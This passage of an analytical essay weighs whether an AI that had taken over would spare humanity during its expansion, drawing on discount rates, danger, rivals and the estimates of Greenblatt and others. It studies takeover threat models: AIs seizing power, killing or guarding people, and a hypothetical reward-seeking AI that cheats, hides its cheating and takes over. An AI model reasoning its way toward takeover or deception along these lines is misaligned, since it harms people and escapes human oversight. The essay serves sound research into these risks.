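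The universe could also end more violently. If dark energy weakened so much that gravity took over, space could eventually collapse in a Big Crunch, which Schilling calls a remote possibility. If dark energy grew denser instead, the expansion could tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms in a Big Rip. Either would limit the time an AI had, but a short delay would matter much only if the end were very near. For a year's delay to lose even a billionth of the reachable universe, the boundary would have to be only three billion light years away, which would require the crunch or the rip to come within about four billion years, before the Sun has burned out.

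## When would a short delay still be too costly for an AI?

A month's delay puts about one part in 66 billion of the reachable universe out of reach. But an AI that values results 1 percent less for every year of waiting would lose about 0.08 percent of what it cares about in the same month, some 55 million times as much. The lost part of the universe is the AI's whole loss only if it doesn't mind waiting, is in no danger while it waits, has no rivals, will take resources anywhere, and judges a loss by its share of the total. An AI that differs in any of these ways might find even a month too long. Some of these differences increase what the AI loses by sparing people only while Earth is its sole industrial base, and others would increase it at any time.

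### Time discounting

Time discounting means valuing a result less the later it comes. If an AI discounts at a yearly rate r, and restraint postpones everything it values by D years, the fraction of value it loses is

loss = 1 − (1 − r)^D

For low rates and short delays, the loss is about r × D, the yearly rate times the delay in years, so at 1 percent a year a one-month delay means a loss of about a twelfth of a percent.

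| Yearly discount rate | Time for a result to lose half its value | Loss from a month's delay | Loss from a year's delay | Month's loss as a multiple of the cosmological loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0012 percent | 58,000 years | 1 part in a million | 12 parts in a million | 66,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 690 years | 0.008 percent | 0.1 percent | 5.5 million |
| 1 percent | 69 years | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 55 million |
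| 5 percent | 14 years | 0.4 percent | 5 percent | 280 million |
| 50 percent | 1 year | 6 percent | 50 percent | 3.7 billion |

The first row matches a threshold in Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research. He expects a very slight concern for people to be too weak if a month's delay sets the AI back by much more than one part in a million. An AI at that threshold would still care half as much about something 58,000 years away as about the same thing today. So even an AI that is extraordinarily patient by human standards could consider a month's delay a significant loss.

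An AI that discounted the future at 1 percent a year would place practically no value on distant galaxies, so it wouldn't matter to the AI how many it lost by waiting. A probe needs at least 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, and by then the value of arriving would have halved about 36,000 times. Even if the AI could spread at nearly the speed of light, most of what it valued would lie within a few hundred light years of the Sun.

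Greenblatt points out that impatience also helps people. An impatient AI has less to gain from seizing power, because much of the value may be gone by the time it has won, and it has more reason to accept a deal that benefits it immediately. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a version of the first point. In its model, a misaligned agent gains from confronting people only if its discount factor, the weight it puts on the next period's reward relative to the current period's, is above a threshold.

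That is reassuring mainly about very impatient AIs. Suppose an AI would have to wait 15 years to benefit from a takeover and the construction that follows. If it discounted at 50 percent a year, it would value the prize at one 33,000th of what it would if it could have it today, and people could easily offer it something better. At 1 percent a year, it would still value the prize at 86 percent. At rates from about a thousandth of a percent to several percent a year, an AI could be patient enough to want to take over but too impatient to accept a month's delay for people it cared about only slightly. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that AIs would give up over a thousandth of their resources to keep people alive. At a 1 percent discount rate, an AI willing to give up just over a thousandth would accept a month's delay but not a year's.

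The shape of the discount curve matters as much as the rate. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the choices of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fit a hyperbolic curve, and that such a curve fits larger models better than smaller ones. On a hyperbolic curve, a result t years away has the value 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply value falls at first. When t is very large, a delay of D years loses only about D/t of the value. Reaching a galaxy ten billion years away a month later would lose one part in 120 billion of its value, about half the cosmological loss. An AI that discounts this way could be as eager as any person to have something this week rather than next and still lose almost nothing by sparing Earth, because there are enough galaxies to outweigh the discount.

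Relying on this would be rash. Hyperbolic discounters reverse their own plans as dates approach, so a superintelligence might replace the curve with a more consistent one. Later tests also found less consistent choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. Most of them, including several that reason before answering, showed no consistent trade-off between the size of the reward and the wait. A chatbot's choices about sums under $100 are also weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do with galaxies.

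Discounting makes sparing people a large sacrifice for an AI only if sparing them delays its expansion, as it does while Earth is its only industrial base. Once industry in space is growing by itself, leaving Earth alone delays expansion very little. The AI still gives up the sunlight that reaches Earth, but that is one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and a higher discount rate does not make that share larger.

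### Danger during the delay

A superintelligence confined to one planet could still lose everything to a war, a rival or its own mistake. If the yearly chance of this is h while Earth is its only base, and close to zero once it has spread, a delay of D years reduces its expected resources by a fraction of about h × D. If h is one in a thousand, a one-month delay reduces them by about 80 parts in a million, over five million times the cosmological loss.

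Very small dangers are enough to matter. An asteroid as large as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs hits Earth roughly once in 100 million years. If such an impact would destroy an AI that had only Earth, the risk would cost it about 50 times as much per year of delay as the shrinking of the reachable universe. (An AI with rockets could probably push the asteroid aside.)

The relevant delay is in setting up an independent base, which may be much shorter than the delay in reaching a given size. A 100-tonne seed that can copy all its own parts takes little of Earth's industry to launch, so the AI could send one as insurance while leaving people their farms and power stations. If the seed takes ten years to develop, the AI is vulnerable for those ten years whether or not it spares people, unless the resources it leaves them would have sped up the work.

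People may themselves be the danger, and sparing them would then raise h as well as prolong it. Christiano thinks an advanced civilisation could make this risk negligible using negligible resources. In the discussion beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, suggested that the AIs could assign several superintelligent police to every person and run the technical systems of human settlements themselves. This would not take much energy compared with what human bodies use. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise expects the infrastructure that keeps people harmless to take only a fraction of the resources the AIs allot to humanity.

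Shulman's proposal would take a larger share of an early AI's energy than of an established one's. If each guard ran on 20 watts, like a human brain, five guards per person would need 0.8 TW in total. That is a negligible share of a Dyson swarm's output. For an AI that starts with 18 TW, it is over 4 percent of its energy, enough to delay the expansion by about 25 days if industry doubles every year.

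Soares thinks removing people would be easier than guarding against them, and he expects them to try to subvert any monitoring. But he compares the resources needed to guard people with those needed to kill them, whereas Shulman compares the resources needed to guard them with everything the AIs own. An AI that cared nothing for people would choose whichever option took fewer resources. One that cared slightly might spend the resources to guard them, and it could also take simpler precautions, such as keeping control of advanced chips. Training a superintelligence has so far looked likely to take a great many of these chips, and an AI in control of industry would already hold the data centres and the factories that make the chips.

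Christiano is confident only about powerful AIs. He thinks a weak one might carry out threats to make people back down, or might be unable to make sure they were harmless without killing them. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin replies to Greenblatt that people would fight if industry were making the planet unlivable, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die if AIs take over, while Greenblatt expects 50 percent.

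Levin's argument applies best to an AI that is visibly wrecking the planet. An AI that leaves people food, power and clean air gives them less reason to fight it, and in its first years it needs human workers anyway. Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a while. Restraint could therefore lower the danger to the AI when that danger is greatest.

Once the AI has spread beyond Earth, it can lose at most one planet to an uprising there, so how much it risks by waiting longer depends on whether Earth is its only base. It would still have to guard people, though, because people with the means to build a rival superintelligence would be a problem at any stage.

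### Rivals

Christiano warns that a delay of a few days, which hardly matters to AIs as a group, could make one of them lose a war. Suppose two AIs of equal size double their industry every two weeks, and one loses three days protecting people, leaving it 14 percent smaller than its rival. If the two later divide everything in proportion to their size, its share falls from 50 percent to 46, and if the larger one takes all, it gets nothing. Forethought argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources, but leaves open whether the leader could grab more than its proportional share. AIs that can make binding agreements could all commit to sparing people, since a delay that every rival accepts changes nobody's share. According to the model in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), rivalry might even protect people, because their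 ability to move from one AI's territory to another's limits how much either can take from them. This requires people to have something worth taking and somewhere to go. A rival makes any delay to one competitor more harmful to it, whether the delay arises on Earth or elsewhere. Alien civilisations could have the same effect at the edge of the reachable universe by claiming galaxies before a late probe arrives.

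### Goals tied to Earth or to nearby resources

An AI might also want something much smaller than the reachable universe. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. If it left people 5 percent of the land, it would give up about 5 percent of what it wanted, and no number of galaxies would make up for that. Greenblatt's low estimates explicitly exclude AIs that prefer resources near Earth.

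A preference for nearby materials could have a similar effect. Earth contains about half the mass of the solar system's four rocky planets, so an AI that wanted rock and metal close to the Sun would give up much of its supply if it preserved the planet. It could still keep people alive in shelters elsewhere, which would use a minute part of that mass.

Other limited goals would give an AI no reason to hurry. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) contrasts open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, which have no limits in space or time, with closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. An AI with only closed-ended goals would have no use for galaxies, so losing access to some by waiting wouldn't matter to it. It might not build much on Earth either.

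An AI whose wants take few resources to satisfy could still be dangerous. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* discusses a hypothetical AI of this kind, which wants reward, approval and its own continued existence. The AI sometimes cheats to get more of them. Its developers catch some of the cheating and train against it, but this mostly makes the AI better at cheating undetected, and eventually it takes over. It would then have little to gain from a fast expansion, but it might see people as a threat to its existence. Whether it spared them would depend on how dangerous they seemed, and hardly at all on the length of the delay.

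An AI that wanted Earth itself would want it just as much after building a Dyson swarm. The argument that an AI would give up little by sparing such a small planet therefore fails for this AI at every stage of its expansion, and it makes no difference that the AI started out here.

### Shares of the universe and whole galaxies

A billionth of the reachable universe is about 17 galaxies by Ord's count, or four by Armstrong and Sandberg's. A month's delay loses 1.5 billion Suns' worth of light, or one Sun for every five or six people alive. A year's delay loses about two Suns per person.

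A reader commenting on the Redwood Research notes argued that an AI could care slightly about people and still never accept such a loss. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Likewise, the reader argued, an AI would put each block of resources to its best use, and preserving Earth might never be the best use of a galaxy. Greenblatt replied that this describes a slight preference, whereas by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a fixed share of resources.

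The two kinds of mind differ in how much they gain from additional resources. Let x be what the AI spends on people, y what it spends on everything else, and w the weight it gives to people. If returns diminish in a particular way, so that the AI's satisfaction is

w × ln(x) + (1 − w) × ln(y)

then it always spends exactly the fraction w on people, whether it owns one star or every star in reach. If its satisfaction is w × x + (1 − w) × y, with no diminishing returns, it spends nothing on people unless w is more than a half. With w at one billionth, the first AI could afford a delay of five and a half years, and the second would not accept a second's delay.

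One reason to expect the second kind is that advanced minds have to compare large and small stakes accurately. One reader thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of ignoring scale, since that habit would badly damage its other abilities. A weak preference can also fail to affect what an AI does. An AI that chose somewhat at random might preserve Earth if that took one decision, but in a plan with many steps, it could switch at any step to something it likes better. And if tiny motives can move an AI, so can tiny motives to use Earth in ways that would leave no room for people, such as restoring its ecosystems or making its economy grow.

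An AI could consistently have diminishing returns and still calculate accurately about galaxies. The objection does show, though, that nobody has a good reason to assume an AI's main goal would have diminishing returns over billions of galaxies. An AI that wanted as many copies of something as possible would value the last galaxy as much as the first. On competing plans for Earth, Greenblatt replies that an AI could destroy the planet for some other purpose and still keep people alive using few resources.

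Greenblatt's better argument is that an AI might care about how it treats the beings it meets as well as about how it finally arranges all matter. This argument doesn't depend on diminishing returns. A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that training on human culture could give AIs a respect for the boundaries of existing creatures. That respect wouldn't lead them to create people, but it would stop them from trampling on people who already exist. AIs with this norm would also have reason to build it into their more powerful successors. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares this to how people would probably be reluctant to let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it safely with very few resources.

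Critics answered that respect for what existing beings actually want is a very narrow target, and that developers who could reliably hit it would already have solved most of the alignment problem. Greenblatt responded that humans have some of this respect even though the target is narrow. Humans are only one example, but they show that a mind can acquire the trait without anyone designing it.

A fixed concern for each person would fall between these two positions, and the length of the delay would then matter. In an example from another reader of Greenblatt's notes, an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 unit and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000, so killing everyone alive would be as bad for it as losing 8.2 million stars. If the stars are as bright as the Sun, a delay of four hours loses that many, although the reader supposed that such an AI would slow its industry to avoid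 the deaths. To accept a year's delay, the AI would have to value each life at more than two stars.

Absolute figures can also make a small sacrifice sound too large to accept. Supporting everyone alive, at a hundred times body weight each, would take about 65 billion tonnes of matter, the mass of an asteroid some four kilometres wide. One reader nevertheless concluded that AIs would not keep anyone in a biological body, having calculated that one person's share of that matter could otherwise perform about 10³⁹ computing operations a second. All the computers that now exist would need billions of years to do what it could do in that second. An AI that refused to give up two stars per person might still care quite a lot about people, but one that refused them a single asteroid would have almost no concern for them.

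An AI that has already expanded beyond Earth can leave Earth alone and give up only one planet and less than a billionth of one star's light. An AI that still depends on Earth's industry gives up the light of 1.5 billion stars if it delays its expansion by a month to spare people. Greenblatt notes that giving people a whole star a few decades later would be a negligible loss to the AI compared with the initial delay. An AI that cares about its share of the total could ignore both losses, but if it cares about the number of stars, starting on Earth could determine whether people live.

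### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt's rough estimate started with his 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gave a small motive a 20 percent chance of failing, because the AIs might be impatient, race one another or never get round to acting on it. People and organisations, he observes, are bad at carrying out tiny priorities unrelated to their other work. He lowered the 20 percent to 15 because the motive might be large. After a small adjustment for the possibility that AIs don't want to expand quickly, he estimated a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people after a takeover, including a 15 percent chance that it would kill everyone.

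In the discussion he became less optimistic and raised the two figures to about 35 and 25 percent. He now thought it only 35 percent likely that AIs would care enough by themselves to use more than one part in 10 billion of their resources to keep people alive. That share would allow a delay of about six and a half months. If industry doubled every year, this would be enough for the 4.4 months lost by leaving people the energy they need to subsist, but not for the further eleven months lost by growing 10 percent more slowly.

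Most of his remaining optimism rests on trade with other civilisations. He thought it 75 percent likely that they would offer AIs enough to make them spare people, provided the AIs cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome. Without trade, people would be spared only if the AIs themselves cared enough about them, which has a 35 percent chance in this estimate. If that concern still failed to protect people 15 percent of the time, industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of them in roughly 70 percent of takeovers.
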